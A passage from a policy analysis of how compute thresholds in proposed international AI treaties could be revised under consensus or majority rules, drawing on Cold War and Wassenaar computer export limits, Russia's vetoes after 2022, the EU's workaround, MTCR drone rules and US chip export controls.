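The reporting threshold and the cluster limit have to change together. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster can reach the reporting threshold but would need a long time to go far beyond it. If the parties lowered the threshold to 10²¹ operations but kept the same cluster limit, that owner would reach it in less than 18 hours. To restore the one-week margin, they would have to cut the cluster limit to 1.6 H100-equivalents, and any computer with two such chips would then have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues consider a cut to eight H100-equivalents possible, though they already expect a limit of 16 to be difficult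 to enforce. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* website, eight is the level that the book calls clearly safe.

Several provisions besides the thresholds need updating. In the paper's draft, the technical body keeps a list of approved training methods, and monitored runs may use only those. Both drafts let officials move the boundary between permitted and forbidden research. Both also cap surprise inspections at 20 per country per year. The Council can change this cap by a majority in the website draft and by consensus in the paper's.

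The drafters doubt that such details belong in the treaty itself. They point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves inspection details to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But moving the training thresholds to an annex could change who controls them. In the website draft, the conference of all parties revises the annexes on the Council's recommendation, with one vote for each party. A Council majority might therefore no longer be enough to change the thresholds, and the draft does not specify what majority the conference would need.

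### Thirty days of emergency power

If waiting for the Council would pose a security risk, the director-general may immediately change a training threshold, the size of a covered cluster or the boundary of restricted research. The change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Suppose the agency tests a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which the treaty allows under monitoring, and finds that it can help a novice make a biological weapon. The director-general lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP that day, and the new limit binds every party at once. Under the website draft, a majority of the Council can then keep the new limit in place. Under the paper's version, the United States and China must both approve it within 30 days. If either refuses, the limit goes back to 10²⁴ FLOP.

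A government that opposes the lower limit loses a month at most, because the change lapses unless that government agrees. It does not have to rebut the evidence or win a vote. A month is also short compared with the time needed to plan and carry out a large project. About 390 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed, can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. A developer who had to postpone such a run could start it as soon as the order lapsed.

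The drafters could have reversed the default, so that an emergency limit stayed in force until the Council agreed to lift it. Whoever wanted the old limit back would then have to persuade the other side. But a mistaken order would be as hard to lift as a sound one, and two rival powers are unlikely to give one official that much control over their AI industries.

In the paper's draft, the two governments appoint the director-general by consensus for a four-year term, renewable once. If they cannot agree on a successor, the draft has no provision for anyone to use the emergency power in the meantime.

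### What the wording leaves open

Neither draft specifies whether the director-general can renew an emergency order. If identical orders can be issued back to back, 12 of them would keep a limit in force for almost a year without the Council's approval. If renewal is forbidden, the drafters would need to define what counts as a new order, because a director-general might lower the ban's threshold to 10²³ FLOP one month and to 9 × 10²² FLOP the next. They could allow one renewal or require new evidence each time.

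The emergency clause also covers "changes," which can include increases. A government might argue that its defenders urgently need a stronger model to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. A temporary increase is riskier than a temporary cut, because a model trained during the increase still exists after the old limit returns. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 26 times the ban's threshold. The drafters could prevent this by restricting the emergency power to reductions.

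In the paper's version, an emergency order might not last even 30 days. One clause keeps the order in effect for that long, but another lets any Council member veto the technical body's decisions. The commentary says this veto covers the body's rapid decisions, and a government could cite that to cancel the order on the first day.

The most important uncertainty is whether the technical body can make ordinary changes itself or only propose them. Under Article III of the paper's version, the body "proposes" changes to technical definitions. But under Article IV it "may modify" the training thresholds through the Article III process, and under Article XIV it "may change" definitions subject to the Council's veto. If the body can only propose a new limit, the old one stays until both governments approve the change; otherwise, the new limit stands unless one of them vetoes it.

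A government determined to block a change can do so whether the treaty requires its approval or only gives it a veto. The wording matters more when a government is undecided or does not want the public to see it opposing a safety measure. If its approval is required, it can delay the change by saying nothing, whereas a veto would force it to object openly. However, the draft sets no deadline for a veto, so even if changes pass unless vetoed, nobody would know when a new limit had become final.

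There is evidence for both readings. The commentary on Article XIV describes technical changes as quick and easy, with a slower review afterwards, which suggests that the technical body can act on its own. But the emergency power suggests that ordinary changes have to wait for the Council. If they didn't, an ordinary change would stay in force until someone vetoed it, while an emergency change would expire after 30 days without approval, so the director-general would have no reason to declare an emergency.

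### Whether consensus protects the limit

Scher and colleagues write that their agreement is "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds" because any relaxation needs a consensus in the Council. This is true of the numerical threshold, since the United States could block a Chinese proposal to raise the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. But China could also block a US proposal to lower it to 10²³, and as training methods improve, an unchanged threshold permits more capable models every year.

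They acknowledge part of the problem, writing that treaties that are hard to weaken by amendment need other ways to become stricter. Their example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its parties have never amended but discuss at conferences every five years. Their own draft has a conference every three years, and they say this interval may need to be shorter. But the conference can only assess how the agreement is working, and the decision remains with the Council. Their main answer is the ban on research into more efficient training. If the ban worked perfectly, the old compute limit would still mean the same thing, and a deadlock would do no harm.

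Consensus also offers no protection when both governments want looser rules. Their AI companies might press them for relief at the same time, or each government might come to believe it could win a race. They could then raise the limit or abolish it, and no other party could stop them. The website draft is safer in this respect because a change would need eight votes if all 15 members voted. However, it has the odd flaw of requiring two-thirds of the Council to exempt one large training run, for example to develop medical technology, but only a simple majority to raise the threshold for everyone.

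In the paper's version, exceptions can loosen the rules without prior consensus. The technical body may allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes that the director-general considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles or AI safety tests, unless a Council member vetoes the exception. Repeated generous exceptions could weaken the ban considerably without changing the official threshold, although either government could stop this if it paid attention.

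One provision in the paper's version helps the side that wants stricter limits. Every run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and either country's inspectors may refuse. If the United States wanted a ban at 10²³ FLOP and China blocked it in the Council, American inspectors could refuse every run above that size, anywhere in the coalition. China could retaliate by refusing runs that American companies wanted, but this would only make the rules stricter. The website draft has no such veto, and a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer.

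The veto blocks tightening mainly below 10²² FLOP, where developers need no permission. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today could take less than 10²² in two to four years. The United States and China would then both have to agree to lower the reporting threshold and the cluster limit, and either could refuse on the grounds that small sites are hard to find.

How often such deadlocks would occur depends on why the two governments signed. Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition that is already very worried about superintelligence, and two such governments would probably agree to lower a limit that no longer worked. The veto becomes a problem when one of them changes its mind, perhaps after a change of leadership. It would also be a bigger problem if the Council grew, as Scher and colleagues expect it may. If each member independently had an 80 percent chance of supporting a change, two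 members would both support it 64 percent of the time, but five would all support it only 33 percent of the time. Real governments do not decide independently, but each new member still adds a possible veto.

### Yearly conferences without a decision rule

An earlier draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require safeguards for those above 10²¹. The parties would meet in Geneva one year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the limit for the ban. The text states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, and a summary adds that the parties will have to lower both thresholds.

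The draft does not specify whether the conference would decide by consensus or by majority vote, and it has no amendment article. The general rules of treaty law would therefore apply, so a change would not bind a party that refused it. Supporters of a simpler procedure could point out that the threshold "will start at" 10²⁴ FLOP, which suggests that the drafters expected the parties to change it without a formal amendment. The parties would still have to agree on how to vote, probably during a dispute over the threshold itself.

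Miotti and Wasil intended a permanent international agency to help with the yearly reviews. The agency would adjust both thresholds, and it could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. But the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating this agency. The draft sets no deadline for the talks and no voting rule for the agency.

Its unit of measurement also needs revision. The draft defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now train with shorter numbers, and the draft has no rule for converting them. Read literally, the definition might exclude most of the operations in a modern training run. The two MIRI-linked drafts avoid this problem because their counting rule covers shorter numbers.

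Miotti and Wasil's treaty also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of the compute used, and both MIRI-linked drafts forbid developing superintelligence by any means. If a compute threshold became outdated, a party could still accuse another of breaking the general prohibition, but this would be difficult to prove before the model existed. Under the MIRI-linked drafts, the accused state could also reply that the treaty expressly allows runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight.

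### Leaving the number to safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would need less frequent revision. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits of the model, their security and their risk management. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would carry out the most sensitive tests. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the states would have to pause the model's development.

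The same institutes would set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. They could also add measures other than compute. They would be well placed to make these decisions because they test new models and would be among the first to notice that smaller ones had become dangerous. An outdated threshold would also do less damage than in a treaty with a ban, because it would only determine which models are audited.

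Scholefield and colleagues suggest neither a figure for the threshold nor a voting rule. Their institutes would form an international network, but each belongs to a government that can give it instructions. If the American and Chinese institutes disagreed about the threshold, the states would still have to reach agreement themselves unless the treaty specified whose view prevailed. When the proposal appeared in 2025, it was also unclear who would represent China. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the country had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that together did similar work.

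Miotti and Wasil suggest reviewing thresholds at least once a year, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators may need to revise them every couple of months. An expert body could perhaps keep up that pace, but governments that have to reach consensus would probably still be discussing one change when the next came due.

### How far apart the proposed limits are

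The first number a treaty sets matters more under consensus than under majority rule, because it stays in force unless every party agrees to change it. Existing proposals differ widely on this number. Scholefield and colleagues list several, including a treaty by Tolga Bilge and plans by the campaign group PauseAI and by Robert Trager and others. Koopmanschap and Barten add *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and others, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote with a different group. The table converts limits on chip speed into H100-equivalents, counting each H100 as 989 trillion operations per second.

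| Proposal | Oversight begins (FLOP) | Ban begins (FLOP) | Cluster limits (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | Monitoring above 16 |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Not listed |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | Not listed | Not listed |
| Al Ramiah and others | Not listed | 10²⁵ | Not listed |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Not listed | Not listed |
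| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | License above about 100, ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | License above about 1,000, ban above about 100,000 |

Bilge's treaty has an additional restriction. Between 10²³ FLOP and the outright ban, only a joint international laboratory could develop models.

The proposed limits for a ban differ by a factor of 1,000, or more than six years of progress if the compute requirement falls threefold each year. The proposed limits for starting oversight differ by a factor of 10,000. Most of these proposals come from people who consider advanced AI extremely dangerous, so governments with less concern and more commercial interest would presumably disagree even more.

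Miotti's two proposals show how quickly an acceptable compute limit can change. The 2023 treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path* sets the ban at 10²⁷ and starts licensing at 10²⁵, which is above the 2023 ban. The two plans have different co-authors and institutions, so the increase does not prove that Miotti changed his mind about the danger. The largest training runs grew quickly in that period, and a ban at 10²⁴ would have covered many more existing models in 2025 than in 2023. Over the same period, better training methods were a reason to lower the limit.

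The initial limit also determines who has to ask for a change. Governments that wanted larger models would have to persuade everyone else to raise a ban set at 10²⁴ FLOP, while governments that feared those models would have to seek a lower limit if the ban began at 10²⁷. A cautious government therefore has good reason to insist on a low initial limit, even if it would accept a higher one under a treaty that was easy to revise. This could make the first agreement harder to reach.

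### A treaty with no number to revise

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence largely avoids the problem of outdated numbers because its principles do not depend on any particular technology. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, considers this flexibility a strength but expects the convention to have limited effect because it exempts national security uses and most private companies.

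The negotiators accepted this trade-off to attract more members. Hoxtell reports that many European governments preferred a modest text with broad participation to an ambitious one that few countries would join. They could accept a modest text because the European Union was preparing stricter rules of its own. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, also pressed for flexibility. China did not take part. A compute treaty could not use this solution, because inspectors need a definite limit to check and the treaty would have to cover the leading AI companies and military projects.

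Scher and colleagues suggest that states could repair a weak AI agreement by negotiating additional treaties, as they have done with space law instead of amending the Outer Space Treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a guide to how long a new treaty takes. The Council made AI a priority in July 2019 and opened the convention for signature more than five years later, in September 2024, even though the convention sets out principles without a numerical limit and China did not take part in the talks. Part of the delay arose because European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks in 2022 while they waited for a negotiating mandate from the EU's member states.

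## Computer and missile limits in export control groups that decide by consensus

Since the Cold War, groups of governments that coordinate their export controls have agreed by consensus on numerical limits for computers. A company needs a license to sell a computer above the limit to certain countries. These groups are the closest precedent for a compute treaty because their members had to keep revising a number as hardware improved, and any member could block a change. Their task was easier in one respect, because they restricted what they sold to others, whereas the parties to a compute treaty would have to restrict themselves.

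### Two groups without a treaty

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and its satellite states. Delegates met in Paris to maintain a common list of restricted goods, and they could stop an export from any member state. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a history for the US Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), reports that after the Cold War the members could no longer agree on which countries to target. CoCom ended in 1994.

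CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia. The members agree by consensus on a list of goods to control, usually at a yearly plenary meeting, and each government then writes the list into its own law. They have less power over one another than CoCom's members had. No member can overturn another's decision to license a sale, and one member may sell a product that another has just refused to sell to the same buyer.

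Neither group is based on a treaty, so once the members agree on a new limit, they can put it into their national regulations without ratifying an amendment. But a government that disagrees with the common limit can also use a different one, as the United States did several times.

### How the computer limit rose

In the 1990s, export officials measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A formula called Composite Theoretical Performance combined several features of a machine into this one estimate of its raw speed. The United States set different limits for different countries and buyers. From 1996, the most disputed were those for "tier 3," a group that included China, India, Pakistan and Russia.

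| US decision | A license was necessary above | Where the limit applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Exports in general |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for others | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for others | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
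| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | Tier 3 |

The 1992 limit applied to rare machines. Before the 1990s the world had only a few supercomputers, with speeds in the low hundreds of MTOPS, and American companies made almost all of them. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By about 2000, mass-produced Pentium systems with several processors had roughly four times that speed, which put them above the 1996 limit for military buyers. By 2004 new desktops reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, exporting many of them to any buyer in Russia or China would have required a license.

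Between 1992 and 2002 the limit rose 974-fold, or about twofold every year. Consensus decisions did not produce this pace. In 1993 the United States raised its limits alone, to 500 MTOPS under CoCom and 2,000 under a separate supercomputer agreement with Japan. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, the other Wassenaar members were still at 28,000, according to *Export Controls* (2002), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which checks the executive branch for Congress. Without a license, American companies could then sell machines almost seven times as fast as their foreign competitors could. State Department officials warned that this might make it harder to reach consensus on other controls.

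Industry had a strong interest in these increases, because an export limit that nobody revises becomes stricter over time, as ordinary products pass it and their makers lose sales. The 2002 increase began with a letter from a manufacturers' group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. A training threshold becomes looser over time, and no company loses sales while the parties wait, so governments would face little commercial pressure to lower it. Although the rapid revision of the computer limit is good evidence that states can raise a limit, it is therefore only weak evidence that they can lower one.

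### Why the unit had to change

Raising the limit could not correct the faults in MTOPS, which the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explained in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula counted operations on short numbers, and chipmakers had since added circuits for such operations to cheap processors, mainly for sound and video. Counting them overstated a machine's capacity for scientific calculation by up to a factor of two.

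The formula also treated clusters of cheap processors much like vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole series of numbers. American officials considered vector machines more important for national security, but an MTOPS limit high enough to exempt ordinary clusters would have exempted many vector machines too.

The replacement was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). It counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the format common in scientific simulation, and gives vector processors three times the weight of others:

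APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N,

where V is the combined peak speed of a computer's vector processors and N that of its other processors, both in trillions of FLOP per second. With the limit at 0.75 WT, a vector machine needed a license above 0.83 trillion FLOP per second, and a machine with ordinary processors above 2.5 trillion. The Bureau described the lower weight as a rough approximation of how the two types compared across a range of applications.

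The new limit of 0.75 WT was far below the fastest machines of the time. In January 2005 an IBM supercomputer had reached 92 trillion FLOP per second. The cluster ranked 320th on the November 2006 TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers had 220 Intel chips and a peak speed of 5.28 trillion FLOP per second. If counted as one computer, it would rate about 1.6 WT, twice the limit, and about 105 of its chips would have been enough to exceed the limit. Chinese organizations already had clusters on the same list, built from parts that anyone could buy, and the Bureau gave this as a reason for not setting the limit lower.

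The other governments accepted the US proposal fairly quickly. American officials presented the 0.75 WT limit in April 2005, the Wassenaar members agreed to it in December, and the US rule took effect in April 2006. Most of the delay came before the proposal. In 1995, a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had already called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. From 1999, experts suggested counting processors, or measuring memory and the connections between processors, but these alternatives were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded in 2001 that no measure was adequate and that the government should drop the controls.

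Supporters of MTOPS replied that a flawed measure was better than none, and defenders of training thresholds give their critics the same answer. The argument delayed a replacement, so for about a decade officials kept adjusting a limit set in a unit they had reason to distrust.

The new unit, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), excludes calculations on short numbers. This corrected the ranking of machines for scientific work, but AI chips now do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. APP is therefore a poor measure of how useful a chip is for AI, and the United States has used other measures in its limits on AI chips since 2022. A compute treaty could have the same problem if it allowed quick changes to its numerical limits but required a full amendment to change its units.

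### Notice to Congress and the audits

American law slowed some of these changes. In 1996 and 1997, exporters' mistakes and evasions embarrassed the government. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory without the necessary licenses, and a Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute. In November 1997 Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for the 1998 fiscal year, which tightened the rules for tier 3 sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS. Exporters had to notify the government before any such sale, and they needed a license if the secretary of commerce, defense, state or energy objected within ten days.

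The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS level, but the new level took effect only six months after he reported to Congress. The report had to cover whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, what military uses computers between the old and new levels would have, and how those uses would affect American security. Moving a country out of tier 3 required 120 days' notice to Congress. President Clinton gave notice on August 30, 2000 that Estonia would leave the tier, and the change took effect on December 28, according to the Federal Register (2000), the government's official journal.

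The six-month wait before an increase in the notice level took effect was long for this market. In July 1999 Clinton announced that the level would rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. By the time that increase took effect, in February 2000, he was already announcing the next one, to 12,500. That one took effect on August 14, and 16 days later he sent Congress another set of changes. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days. An attempt to repeal the provisions failed in the House in May 2003, by 207 votes to 217.

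Notice to Congress could also delay a change that Wassenaar had already approved. The members agreed to raise the APP limit in December 2009, but the president did not send Congress the required report until February 7, 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That delay only kept an old restriction in place for longer. Under a compute treaty, a legislature that feared its government would relax the limits might demand the same right to advance notice. Unless the law exempted reductions, the notice requirement would also delay the reductions needed to keep the limit effective. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of 3.6 during a similar 14-month delay.

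The reports were often poor. GAO told Congress in February 2000 that it could not assess the 1999 increase because the government had justified it with the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the January 2001 increase inadequately justified as well.

Its most detailed criticism concerned the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. The president's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips, which came close to this speed, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. When GAO contacted them, only Unisys was making such a server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one. The prediction had come from the industry, and the Commerce Department told GAO that it lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign supply.

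The report also did not analyze what China or Russia could do with the faster machines. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the US Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials told the auditors that they had chosen the level based on the market and what the government could control, not on military uses. The commercial case for raising the limit was also weak. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 license applications for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one.

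The Commerce Department disagreed with the audit and said its review had been thorough. The State Department accepted some of the criticism but argued that buyers could link smaller computers into clusters, so controls on large ones no longer worked. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. The dispute resembles the current one over whether developers can train a large model across many small sites. It suggests that even a single government may have to set a limit before it settles such a question.

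The government's forecast about the Itanium servers was perhaps a year or two early, a modest error. The lack of any security analysis was more serious, because Congress could not judge what the country gave up with each increase. The audits did not change this, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report on the new APP limit did not fully meet the law's requirements either. Congress could make the president wait and explain an increase, but the limit could rise even if the explanation was inadequate.

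### Russia's veto after 2022

Until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the main complaint about Wassenaar was that it was slow. Adding a technology to the list takes up to three years, according to CSIS's analysis *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, and the pandemic slowed the process further. The plenary of late 2022 was the first since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).

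After the invasion, Russia began to veto additions. Proposals to control quantum technology, advanced semiconductor tools and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) could not pass, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that Russia has also blocked new entries in two similar groups, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

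Russia had a direct interest in keeping the lists short. According to SIPRI, the United States, the European Union and others based part of their wartime trade restrictions on the lists these groups had drawn up with Russia's participation. The European Union bans the sale to Russia of everything on its own list of dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. If Russia allowed an item onto the Wassenaar list, it would therefore normally be unable to buy that item from Europe.

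The other members cannot expel Russia, because expulsion also needs consensus. According to a summary of the CSIS analysis in WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls, Russia values its membership for the status and for the chance to veto proposals that could harm its interests. A compute treaty that decides by consensus would face the same problem. Unless its text allows the parties to suspend a member's vote, a government that has become hostile to the treaty can do more damage by staying and blocking changes than by leaving.

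Despite the veto, members still agreed on some changes at their plenary in December 2025. They updated entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic materials and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement chair's statement. The European Union's export control list of November 2026 includes the latest decisions of Wassenaar and similar groups, along with controls that EU member states adopted outside those groups. The next table gives examples from National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

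| Item | Old control | New control | Effect | How governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rechargeable battery cells | Above 350 watt-hours per kilogram | Above 500 | Looser | Consensus in an export control group |
| Single-mode industrial lasers (general limit) | Above 1 kilowatt | Above 2 kilowatts | Looser | Consensus in an export control group |
| Underwater vision and lighting systems | Listed | Removed | Looser | Consensus in an export control group |
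| Machines that make DNA and RNA | Chains longer than 1,500 bases | Chains longer than 500 bases | Stricter | Consensus in the Australia Group |
| Data-center chips | TPP of at least 6,000 | Also 1,600 to 6,000 if computing is dense enough | Stricter | EU member states only |
| Equipment for extreme ultraviolet chipmaking | Fewer types listed | Four more types | Stricter | EU member states only |

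The Australia Group, which controls goods useful for chemical and biological weapons, is the only one of the four main export control groups without Russia. Its members also decide by consensus, yet they tightened the limit for DNA and RNA machines to a third of its earlier value. The contrast suggests that who the members were mattered more than the decision rule. The comparison is imperfect because the groups control different technologies, and many industrial limits needed loosening anyway as the products became common. But Russia's position still allowed that loosening, since a member that wants fewer controls has no reason to veto it.

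### Matching controls outside the consensus

Governments that supported the blocked proposals began adopting them separately. France introduced national controls on quantum technology in February 2024. The Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden also adopted their own lists, according to *EU updates dual-use control list* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. In September 2024 the United States created an exception that lets companies export certain new technologies without individual licenses to countries with equivalent controls, according to CSIS. This gave other governments a reason to adopt the controls too.

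Separate lists can differ in wording and coverage, so an exporter may look for the country with the mildest rules. European law partly remedies this. Governments report their national lists to the European Commission, which publishes them, and any member state may then require licenses for items on another's list. The latest compilation has entries from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

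A common EU list was harder to arrange. The Commission may update the list only to reflect commitments that the member states have accepted in the export control groups or by treaty, and Russia was blocking any new ones in Wassenaar. In May 2024, EU ministers supported a search for a solution (Export Compliance Daily, *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*, 2024). The solution they found a year later needed no new law. On May 23, 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement," although Wassenaar had not adopted the controls.

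The Commission treated these promises as a sufficient basis for its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had two months to object. Neither did, and the list took effect on November 15, less than six months after the governments made their promises. The list put the additional items, including quantum computers and very fast chips, in a separate "500 series." Britain adopted similar entries in December.

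The second round followed the same steps. The member states accepted more commitments on April 15, 2026, the Commission adopted the new list on September 14, and the list took effect on November 20. In July the Commission sought a five-year extension of its power to update the list. Norway, which is outside the EU, normally copies the EU list into its own regulations, as Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains.

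The 2026 list includes limits on AI hardware. The earlier control covered chips with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. The new one adds data-center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they also have a TPP of at least 5.92 per square millimeter of relevant silicon. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the two TPP limits are about 38 percent and 10 percent of an H100's. A data-center chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 would need a license if its relevant silicon covered 270 square millimeters or less.

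The workaround shows that governments can revise technical limits in months once they no longer need a hostile member's consent. All the EU states still had to accept the commitments, so this was also consensus, but among governments with similar aims. Finding the workaround took much longer than using it, since Russia had begun blocking new entries in 2022 and the EU's common controls took effect only in late 2025.

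A veto in a compute treaty would be harder to bypass than Russia's veto in export control groups. Russia buys many of the technologies whose control it has blocked but is only a minor supplier of them, so the other governments could control most of the trade without it. A lower training threshold would lose much of its value if the United States or China did not adopt it. Matching export controls could help if the obstructing state depended on imported chips, since the suppliers could restrict its access, but the controls could do little about chips it already had.

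### Drones under a limit written for missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime shows what can happen when a powerful member wants a looser limit and fails to get it. Such a member cannot simply act at home, as it could if it wanted a stricter limit. The seven leading industrial democracies formed the group in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, including Russia, and is also voluntary. Members promise to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to requests for the most sensitive systems, known as Category I, which include missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometers.

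The same limit applies to unmanned aircraft. This caused few difficulties while large drones were rare, but drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper later fell into the same category as cruise missiles. Piloted aircraft are exempt, even though a fighter jet can carry more and fly farther. The problem arose because a new product met a definition written for other weapons, not because improvements in hardware had made the number too low.

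From 2017 the United States submitted a series of proposals to relax the rules for some drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Supporters argued that foreign manufacturers were taking sales from American ones, while opponents wanted to preserve standards that many experts regard as effective. The proposals did not win consensus, and on July 24, 2020, the Trump administration announced that it would change its own interpretation of the rules. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, made the official case that day in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), which described the failed attempt at reform and presented the change as a responsible way to apply the existing guidelines. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, pointed instead to years of lobbying by American weapons manufacturers.

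The new policy removed the presumption of denial for drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers per hour, according to World of Aviation. Speed is a reasonable way to separate a surveillance drone from a cruise missile, and the other members might have agreed to it in a less hostile period. But because the United States acted alone, it no longer had to offer them anything in exchange for their agreement.

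In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration gave officials more flexibility to consider Category I exports, including military missiles, to partners with strong export controls of their own, according to CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*. On September 15 the second Trump administration went further and announced that it would review drone exports as it does exports of piloted fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, an official told Reuters that the United States would become the leading supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey, a member of the group, and China, a nonmember.

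The limit of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometers is still in the guidelines, but the United States, the largest arms exporter, no longer applies it to drones as the group once expected. Some American analysts think the change was too small. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that selling capable missiles and drones to allies now improves security, and that the presumption of denial needs radical reform. The paper may be right about the weapons, but a member that accepts its reasoning can decide for itself when a common limit no longer serves its purpose.

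A party to a compute treaty could try the same approach. If it could not get the training threshold raised, it might declare that a new way of improving a model was not "training," or that linked data centers were not one cluster. Unlike members of a voluntary arrangement, the other parties to a binding treaty could call this a breach. They would still need a body with authority to decide which interpretation was correct, and if that body also worked by consensus, the accused state could block its decision.

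## Compute thresholds set by one government or by the European Union

Vetoes account for only part of the delay in updating a technical limit. Some delay remains even when one authority can change the limit alone. The United States has set its own limits on AI chip exports since 2022, and the European Commission can revise the training compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without any foreign government's approval. Either can act within months. But chipmakers have designed products around the American limits, successive administrations have reversed them, and the European threshold appears never to have changed.

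### Chip limits and the chips designed to pass them

In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia and AMD that they would need licenses to ship certain chips to China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). On October 7 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also ran the older computer limits, issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered a chip only if its Total Processing Performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of exactly 4,800. BIS would presume that it should refuse a license for most sales of such chips to China that met both conditions.

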